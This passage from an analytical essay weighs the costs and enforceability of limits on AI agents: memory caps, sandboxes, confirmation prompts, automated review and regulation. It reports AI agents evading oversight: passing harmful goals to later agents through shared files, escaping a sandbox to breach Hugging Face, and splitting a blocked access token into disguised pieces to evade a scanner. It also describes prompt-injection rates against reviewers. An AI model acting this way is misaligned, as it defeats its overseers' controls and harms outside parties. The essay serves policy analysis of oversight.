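These tests measure how well a chatbot keeps up with a person over months, but an agent on a long job needs memory to keep track of its own work. If it spends three days moving a company's software to a new system, it will fill its context window many times over, and without notes on which parts are finished and which fixes failed, it would repeat work. It needs those notes only until the job is done, so a cap that takes effect at the end of a task would preserve this benefit. However, the next agent would have to learn the company's conventions again.

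### The shared folder

Even if a company keeps its promise to store no agent memory, one session can affect later ones through shared files. Suppose a coding agent has no notes or product memory and starts each task with a new context window, but can write to a folder that the whole team uses. On Monday, a user tells it to stop asking about deletions, and it saves a file called "working practices" saying that deletions need no approval. On Tuesday, another agent working on a different job reads the file and follows it.

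This also happens in experiments. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful goals given to one agent influenced a later one in 71% of runs with a memory tool. Removing the tool reduced this to 11% but didn't eliminate it, because agents used ordinary files instead. OpenAI's agents found another way to pass on information when they turned an internal service into a message board.

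Closing the folder would not be enough either. The agent could leave the same sentence for a later agent to read in a code comment, a branch name or an email to the user. Narrower file access leaves fewer of these places, but some of the agent's output has to survive, because a coding agent is useless if its code isn't kept. A workable cap has to separate the work a user asked for from whatever else the agent leaves behind.

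A commitment to bounded memory could read: "When a task ends, the harness deletes everything the agent wrote, except the work the user requested and a list of memory entries. The user can read and delete every entry. Each entry records the task it came from and expires after 30 days, and the agent can't extend that period. No entry can grant a permission or waive a confirmation. This rule covers every place where one agent can write and a later agent can read. Later agents treat anything there that the harness can't delete as untrusted input."

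This is close to the recommendation in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls for separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories, and describes minimal, reviewable and revocable storage as the safest default. The ban on permissions in memory is a response to the results of Liang and colleagues. Permissions would exist only as settings in the harness, where a vague note can't widen them.

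The rule would also need a maximum task length. Otherwise, a developer could define "managing the user's inbox" as one task that never ends. Thirty days is arbitrary, and a shorter period would suit agents that handle money or live systems.

An inspector could test compliance by giving an agent a random code word, ending the task and searching for the word everywhere a later agent can read. Cloud services that keep nothing between requests, and that outsiders can check, would make this search easier. The test would catch careless storage but could miss a deliberate message, since an agent could disguise the word or hide it in the code it was asked to write. Later agents should therefore also treat work left by earlier agents as data rather than instructions, much as CaMeL does with untrusted text.

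The deletion rule also doesn't cover training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train its models, unless the user has switched this off. An agent's notes could therefore be deleted on schedule and still influence a later model. Because nobody can reliably remove information from a model's weights, the commitment would have to forbid training on those notes.

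## What the limits cost in usefulness

A usefulness cost is the work, time, attention or computing that people lose because a limit is in force. It has five parts:

- Waiting time. The agent sits idle until someone answers, and a prompt that appears at midnight may wait until morning.
- Human attention. Someone has to stop other work, read the request and decide.
- Failed tasks. A limit sometimes blocks an action that the job needed. CaMeL, for example, lowered task completion even for the strongest models.
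- Extra computing. A second model that reviews actions uses tokens, and so does each retry after a refusal.
- Tasks never attempted. If an agent stops every few minutes, its user won't give it an overnight job.

The last part is the hardest to measure, because a job that nobody started leaves no record. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning. If a person had to approve every command, those jobs would stop soon after everyone went home.

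Developers can often exchange one kind of cost for another. Automated review, for instance, replaces human attention with computing, which is usually cheaper.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex can read files, edit them inside a chosen folder and run commands there without internet access. Anything else has to wait for the user's approval, even a routine network request or a short Python script. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides on those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, stresses that only the reviewer changes. The sandbox keeps the same writable folders and closed network.

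*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 crossed its boundary, and the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

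If the user needs 30 seconds for each decision, 720 approvals take six hours and three take 90 seconds. If the user also takes five minutes to notice each prompt, the agent is idle for another 60 hours with 720 approvals and another 15 minutes with three.

The sandbox saves people even more time than Auto-review does. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would have taken a person about 83 hours. The sandbox removes 77 of those hours, and Auto-review removes nearly all of the remaining six. This matches the principle in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* that everyday actions should run without interruption inside a bounded environment, while riskier ones should stop for review.

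In return, Auto-review provides somewhat less certainty. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections designed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trajectory Labs, testing for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, found that 5.83% of its planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

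They also argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because frustrated users remove the limits. Some switch to full access, which turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that starts with "python", and many Claude Code users have done much the same. One configuration file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off. How much a limit reduces usefulness therefore affects how much protection it gives, unless users cannot switch it off.

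### When a prompt is worth its cost

A confirmation prompt pays for itself when

p × c × H > k

where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous actions that the person catches, H is the average harm avoided by catching one, and k is the cost of one prompt. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that a prompt costs 50 cents, which is 30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the harm has to exceed 0.50 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.136), or about $36,800. With the 5% rate that Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts, it has to exceed $100,000.

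The table adds three other arrangements. The chances and costs are illustrative, while the catch rates come from Anthropic's August study.

| Arrangement | Chance of danger | Share caught | Cost per check | Harm must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person approves every action | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $0.50 | $36,800 |
| The same, after 50 prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $0.50 | $100,000 |
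| Person approves only a short list of risky actions | 1 in 100 | 13.6% | $0.50 | $370 |
| Automated review of every action | 1 in 10,000 | 89% | $0.01 | $110 |
| Person approves every action as well as automated review | 1 in 10,000 | 0.57% more | $0.50 | $880,000 |

The short list needs a hundredth as many prompts to prevent the same amount of harm, even though the person is no more attentive, because each prompt is a hundred times more likely to concern something dangerous. The figure in the last row is so high because people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that automated review had missed, out of 1,053 in all. This is evidence against adding a prompt for every action on top of automated review. It is weak evidence about a few well-chosen prompts, especially prompts about what the user wanted, which automated review often gets wrong.

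The result depends heavily on H, which nobody knows well. Most mistakes by a coding agent cost far less than $36,800, since someone can restore a file or rerun a test, but a few cost far more. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. For a $4 million harm, a 50-cent prompt with a 13.6% catch rate breaks even if about one action in a million would cause that much harm. (A prompt would not have stopped that attack, because the agents got out through a flaw and never asked for permission.) An average based on ordinary accidents would therefore underestimate the value of a check that also catches rare disasters.

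The formula also omits the usefulness lost by refusing a harmless action, which is small if the agent can work around the refusal. In Claude Code, for example, a mistaken block by the automated reviewer usually requires one retry.

A more serious omission is that the person who answers the prompt may not be the one harmed. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch or breaks into another company's server, the user has saved 50 cents by skipping the prompt, while someone else bears the loss. Users will therefore switch off some prompts that would be worth keeping if everyone's losses were counted.

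### Anthropic's 25% figure

Anthropic has published one estimate of how much permission prompts reduce output. It reported in August that, among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, people using the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual prompts would reduce the number of pull requests by about a fifth.

That figure is probably too high, because the users chose the mode themselves. Someone who runs agents all day has the strongest reason to turn off prompts and would produce more pull requests anyway. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for earlier output.

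This selection effect can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers who adopted AI tools early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. In a simple comparison of users and non-users, that difference would have looked like an effect of the tools. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

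In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, reaching the goal in the tenth month. The main estimate from He and colleagues attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI and the rest to changes that affected the whole company. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so developers were not simply splitting their work to meet the target, and the share later reversed did not rise.

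But the extra code had to go through review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

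Extra code is worth less if it has to wait for review, so a prompt that slows down the writing of code may delay the finished product very little. But the people who answer prompts are often the same people who review code. If they spend six hours approving commands, they have six hours less for review, which is already holding up the work, and each prompt then costs more than the wages for the 30 seconds spent answering it.

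The decline in human review also weakens the argument that prompts can be dropped because someone will check the code before it goes into use. By the end of the study, about a third of this company's pull requests got no human review. An agent's other side effects, such as deleting data or sending an email, may not appear in a pull request.

### From code to finished software

Unlike He and colleagues' study of the company, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much software developers released, using more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and tracked both for 30 weeks. The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30 for agents that work alongside the developer, first for all such agents and then for Claude Code. A commit is a saved set of code changes,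 and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | All agents of this kind | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +741.3% | +981.2% |
| Commits | +109.1% | +199.2% |
| Pull requests | +65.5% | +145.5% |
| Projects contributed to | +25.5% | +49.2% |
| Releases | +20.3% | +29.2% |

With every generation of tools combined, including autocomplete and agents that work on their own, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%.

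Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human effort. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and L is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. If L stays at 1 and X rises from 1 to 1.25, output rises by about 10%. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

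The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 25%. In the table, releases rose by about 0.2 percentage points for each point of growth in pull requests among Claude Code users, and by about 0.3 points among users of all such agents. At those rates, 25% more pull requests would mean roughly 5% to 8% more releases. This conversion is rough because nobody has measured auto mode's effect on releases, and it still assumes that auto mode caused the full 25%.

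Releases are an imperfect measure too. One release can contain more improvements than another, and companies use a lot of valuable code internally without ever releasing it publicly. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effect on releases built up gradually, so some of the gains may arrive later. However, their evidence from four app marketplaces is consistent with the release figures. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

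A limit therefore probably reduces finished work much less than it reduces code output, at least while people remain the bottleneck. This could change as AI takes over more of the later stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood relays advice that managers look for places where AI can relieve those bottlenecks, including approval red tape. A company that followed this advice would speed up review and releases, and any remaining confirmation prompt would then hold up more of the finished work.

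### What tighter isolation cost the laboratories

Users notice the burden of a confirmation prompt immediately, but most of the burden of isolation falls on the developer. OpenAI did not quantify the expense and delay that followed the Hugging Face incident. In mid-August, it said that a significant number of tasks involving its Astra model were still paused until they could move to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, which reduced the delay's harm to safety research.

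Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before the July incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. If the engineers were away for two to three months, the effort took about 25 to 38 engineer-years. Only part of that time went to isolation, because the work also covered reliability and privacy.

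Anthropic also stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in April to fix faulty tasks and rewards that taught models to cheat, so the delay shouldn't be counted as a cost of containment.

Much of this spending went to removing shared services and standing access rights that both companies had built up over years of faster work. A developer that isolated its environments from the start would avoid some of this expense, but its research would slow down earlier.

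Monitoring, by contrast, permanently requires extra computing. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. The percentage applies only to monitored activity, so if OpenAI monitored half of its model use, for example, the total computing for model use would rise by about 10%.

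OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for this overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that auto mode's reviewer uses. Not charging for the checks gives users less reason to turn them off, but it gives the companies a reason to make them cheaper.

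Even a 20% overhead can cost little compared with human attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 a month per developer in April 2026. A check that added 20% to that bill would cost about $170 a month, less than three hours of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

### Whether longer jobs raise the cost

The number of prompts grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the chance of finishing a job without interruption falls exponentially. If each action has a probability q of stopping the agent, a job with n actions finishes without a stop with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In OpenAI's snapshot, q is 7.2% if a person approves every action that crosses the sandbox boundary and 0.03% with Auto-review. The formula assumes that stops are independent. In practice they probably cluster, which would make uninterrupted jobs more common than the formula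 implies.

| Actions in the job | No stop, with a person approving | No stop, with Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 47% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 97% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 5% |

A person who approves actions one by one can therefore supervise a short job without too much effort, but can't leave the agent alone with a long one. Automated review lets the agent work alone for perhaps a few thousand actions before the reviewer's rare mistakes become a problem. The version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and stopped after 20 blocks in a session. At that rate, a harmless job would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls. If no person was available to take over, the harness ended the run.

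People supervise agents less closely on complex work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

Approving actions one at a time also protects less over a long job. OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable to someone who saw only that step. OpenAI later added a monitor that watches the whole session and can pause such a run for the user. The first version was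 deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to interrupt less.

Limits take little away from an agent's usefulness when the work they add doesn't depend on how many actions the agent takes. An engineer sets up a sandbox once, and the agent can then take ten actions or 10,000 inside it without asking anyone. Someone has to change the setup when the agent needs a new tool or connection, so a sandbox needs the least upkeep when the work stays much the same. A harness can renew a narrow access token automatically for as long as the task lasts. Deleting an agent's notes disrupts its work little if it happens only when the task ends. Monitoring costs more in total as a job gets longer, but it can remain the same share of the computing bill.

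Confirmation can also take little of the user's time if it covers only a few kinds of action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's researchers estimated, a job with 10,000 actions would need about 80 prompts. At 30 seconds each, those would take 40 minutes, compared with six hours for the 720 boundary crossings in OpenAI's snapshot. The harness could reduce the waiting time further by holding these actions while the agent continues with other work. Deleting old branches, for example, can usually wait until morning. The user would then get one list of deletions to approve, although they could easily approve a list of 80 as carelessly as 80 separate prompts.

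## What makes a limit binding

Even a limit with few drawbacks lasts only as long as the people who can remove it choose to keep it. How binding it is depends on who can lift it, how quickly, and what they lose by doing so. The table lists ways of keeping a limit, from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| How the limit is kept | Who can lift it | How fast | What it costs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
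| Default setting | The developer, and usually the user | Minutes | Nothing |
| Published policy | The company's executives and board | Days or weeks | Criticism and lost trust |
| Contract | Both parties, or one if the terms allow it | At renewal or after a notice period | Damages or a lost customer |
| Statute | The legislature | Months or years | Political effort (a company that ignores the law risks fines) |
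| Technical lock | Whoever holds the keys | As soon as all the key holders agree | Depends on their agreement |

A technical lock could require the servers running an agent to accept only harness software digitally signed by both the developer and an outside body. The developer then couldn't release a version without the sandbox unless the outside body signed it. If the developer holds both signing keys, the lock is just a setting that takes a little longer to change. A limit can also be a lock for one person and a setting for another. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrator can stop staff from bypassing permission checks but can also reverse that decision, and Anthropic could remove the feature.

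A limit that is hard to withdraw may still require very little. For example, a law that requires "appropriate oversight" could stay in force for decades without making clear whether an agent needs permission to delete anything.

### Time inconsistency

A promise that makes sense today may not be in its maker's interest when the time comes to keep it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses there can announce that it will never build dams to protect them. But once people have built the houses, protecting them becomes the government's best choice. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement.

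Suppose a developer promises customers in January that its agents will never delete shared data without a person's approval. The promise wins $10 million in business and costs $6 million to keep, so it is worth making. By June the customers have paid, and dropping the promise would save most of the $6 million. If nothing stops the developer from doing that, customers who expect it to won't pay extra for the promise in January. A penalty of more than $6 million would solve the problem if it were certain to follow a broken promise. The developer would keep its promise, never pay the penalty and end up $4 million better off.

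The penalty has to be larger if the developer might not get caught. If G is the gain from breaking the promise and d is the chance of detection, the penalty F deters a breach only when d × F > G. With a 10% chance of detection, the $6 million gain requires a penalty of more than $60 million.

A developer may also drop a promise because it has learned that the promise does no good, and a heavy penalty for dropping it would then keep a bad rule in place. Outsiders often can't tell why a developer dropped a promise, as the dispute over Anthropic's best-known one shows.

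### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The original promise was about developing models rather than the five limits on agents, but it was the most prominent attempt by an AI company to bind itself.

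Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding measures are now among the industry recommendations. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. The company also cited slow government action and security requirements that it might be unable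 to meet alone.

Karnofsky, who argued in 2012 for tools over agents, now works at Anthropic and led the policy revision he discusses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that under the old policy, the company might have to stop development if the people assessing risk declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He also worries that the policy led security staff to focus on preventing model theft at the expense of many small improvements elsewhere.

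Critics of Anthropic's new scaling policy objected mainly to how the company had benefited from the old one. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects several of their arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the old policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Ruben Bloom said that employees had reassured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company pushed it anyway, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account for breaking a promise.

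Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which contained an escape clause. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but he concludes that the experiment in self-government is over and that only statements of intent remain.

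In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund viewed the policy negatively at first, then more favourably. They prefer openness about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports.

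Both explanations seem partly right. Anthropic learned from experience that its thresholds were hard to apply, and a good rule should change when that happens. But it didn't need experience to know that pausing alone would be expensive. By 2026 it had also received much of the trust it could gain from the promise, which fits time inconsistency. Karnofsky predicts that a company that made such a commitment only to look good would abandon it once keeping it became expensive. He takes this as a reason not to make such promises, but it is an equally good reason to attach a penalty to breaking them.

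Most of the promises that survived were ones Anthropic was already keeping. For example, it still commits to maintaining its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Access tokens that expire and prompts that treat silence as refusal are more like these safeguards than like a pause. They already work in products, their cost is known, and nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky also observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that companies already follow.

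### How quickly a policy can change

Version 3.0 took effect in February, and Anthropic then issued version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

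The policy also preserves safeguards less strictly, through risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the safeguards in place, and Anthropic must then either follow that description or report any noteworthy change, usually in the next report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, lists internal monitoring and security controls among the safeguards against sabotage by its models. If a later report described an escape-tested sandbox, Anthropic could still remove it but would have to explain why. Karnofsky says that the prospect of explaining a change has already discouraged staff from weakening safeguards.

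A notice period would strengthen a company's policy on limits for AI agents with little added burden. If the company had to announce any weakening 90 days in advance, it couldn't drop a limit in the week before a release. Employees and customers would also have time to object.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI models is at an earlier stage. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft, published in September, aims to keep people in meaningful control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. These are instructions for training a model. They would become architectural limits only if the harness could end the agent's process whether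 or not the model cooperated. Even a final version would be a published policy, which Microsoft could rewrite.

### Contracts

Another Microsoft document with a similar name, the *AI Code of Conduct*, is already binding because it is part of the terms on which customers buy Microsoft's AI services. Customers must put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, including decisions and actions, even when an application acts autonomously. A customer who deploys an agent without these controls is in breach of contract, but the obligation does not bind Microsoft itself.

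A large customer could negotiate terms that bind the developer. A hospital buying a coding agent might require the developer to keep a confirmation prompt for deletions, give 90 days' notice before changing it, and pay for any data the agent deletes without a prompt. The lost data would be the hospital's own, so the hospital would have a good reason to enforce the contract.

Contracts work less well when the harm falls on someone outside the contract. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could not have relied on a contract between OpenAI and its customers. The parties to a contract can also agree to drop a limit that protects outsiders, and many customers want fewer confirmation prompts.

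### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These areas concern how a company supervises itself. They include none of the five limits and leave open what the company's agents may do.

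The details of the agreement could still include these limits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards due by 31 January 2027 and board reviews also scheduled for that month. The auditors would have the most to check if the standards required an escape test for every environment in which a model runs code, rather than just "adequate" controls. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may not yet know what expertise the auditors will need.

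The Accord is somewhat harder to abandon than a company's own policy because six companies made the promise together and to a president, but they face no fine for breaking it. That might change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the Accord legal force. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

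### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a general legal duty of human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

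This is a duty to make intervention possible. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens, so an agent that works all night with a stop button nearby might comply. The one strict exception is for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biological features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it would be disproportionate.

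The Act also requires record-keeping and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Good cybersecurity might call for a sandbox or narrow access rights in a particular product, but the Act doesn't prescribe either, and it sets no cap on memory. "High-risk" mainly covers listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent wouldn't usually count as high-risk.

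Article 14 has not taken effect yet either. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A statute is harder to withdraw than a company policy, but the EU postponed these duties within about eight months of the European Commission's proposal in November 2025.

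### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The Act therefore makes developers answerable for breaking their published promises, as long as those promises are in the framework.

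The Act doesn't require any of the five limits, but a company can bring one under the law by writing it into its framework. OpenAI has done this to some extent in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law and includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). If OpenAI ran a covered model with no sandbox at all, the attorney general would have a case.

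The sentence would be much less useful against a bad sandbox. It appears in a list of security measures, under insider threats, and "by default" allows exceptions. An environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July would probably satisfy it. The framework also covers released models but only some internal uses, and the escapes happened during internal research and testing.

OpenAI can also change the sentence. Several executives and committees may propose an update, the legal department oversees the process, and a board committee reviews material changes. OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material update to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might not learn that a limit was removed until a month later. The Act penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, as long as the new version still meets the Act's requirements.

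This arrangement gives companies a reason to put modest promises in the enforceable document and ambitious ones elsewhere. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond legal requirements, separate from its governance framework. Anthropic also separates its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties, from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Different legal definitions of risk are one innocent reason for this separation, but a sandbox test that appears only in the voluntary document would be harder to enforce.

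The size of the penalty matters too. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught, a single $1 million fine outweighs the gain from breaking a limit only if that gain is less than $100,000. The threat would be much stronger if a court counted every run without a sandbox as a separate violation.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As described there, none prescribes any of the five limits, but the proposals would affect those limits in different ways.

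| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Likely effect on the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Leaves the choice of limits to companies and states, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator could ask for limits as a condition of release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Gives developers a financial reason to keep sandboxes and narrow access rights |

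The SAFE AI Act would fit the 2026 incidents best because the victims were outside organisations and much of the harm came from internal tests. Approval before release would come too late for a model that escapes during training. Liability also avoids vague wording, since a court can ask what the agent did to the victim without first deciding what counts as a good sandbox. However, a developer may not be able to pay for a very large disaster, and most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

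### Payments: a confirmation rule with years of use

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) already requires human confirmation for electronic payments. A bank or other payment provider must apply strong customer authentication, which means the customer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the provider must also tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient, so the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

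The detailed rules applied from September 2019, but regulators gave online shops and card issuers until the end of 2020 to adapt. General use therefore came about five years after the directive.

Exemptions reduce the number of prompts. A customer can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the skipped payments total more than €100 or there have been more than five in a row. Customers can also exempt recipients by listing them as trusted, and a regular payment of the same amount to the same recipient needs approval only the first time. A provider can exempt larger payments that its software rates as low-risk, only if its overall fraud rate is low enough.

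| Online card payment | Maximum fraud rate for the exemption |
| --- | --- |
| Up to €100 | 0.13% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% |

A provider whose fraud rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption. If a payer's bank doesn't require strong authentication, the payer generally bears none of the loss from a fraudulent payment. Companies can make payments more convenient by skipping strong authentication, but they generally pay for the resulting fraud.

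The rule seems to have reduced some kinds of fraud. In their *Report on Payment Fraud* (2024), the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found less fraud in payments with strong authentication than in those without it, especially for cards. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. That gap overstates the effect, because international payments would probably be riskier anyway. The rule also does little against criminals who persuade customers to make the payment themselves.

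The loss from abandoned purchases is less certain. In a 2019 forecast prepared for Stripe, a payment company, 451 Research estimated that Europe's online economy could lose €57 billion in the first year. Stripe sells software that helps shops handle authentication, so it had an interest in a large number, and a forecast doesn't measure how many customers gave up. Some of those who did would have bought the same thing later or from another shop.

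Payments are a good precedent for tying an approval to exact details and for making companies earn exemptions. But the comparison with agents fails in several ways:

- A bank stands between the buyer and the seller and can refuse a payment. An agent's harness often belongs to the same developer or user who wants fewer interruptions.
- Authentication mainly establishes who is asking. An agent usually does have its user's authority, and the doubt is whether the user wants this particular action. The closest parallel is the customer whom a criminal has persuaded to pay, and there authentication performs badly.
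- An amount and a recipient describe a payment almost completely, whereas no two fields can describe the effects of a script.
- People notice missing money on a bank statement, which lets regulators measure fraud. A deleted file may go unnoticed for months.
- A person makes a few payments a day. An agent can take thousands of actions, and people often approve by habit long before that.

### A model clause

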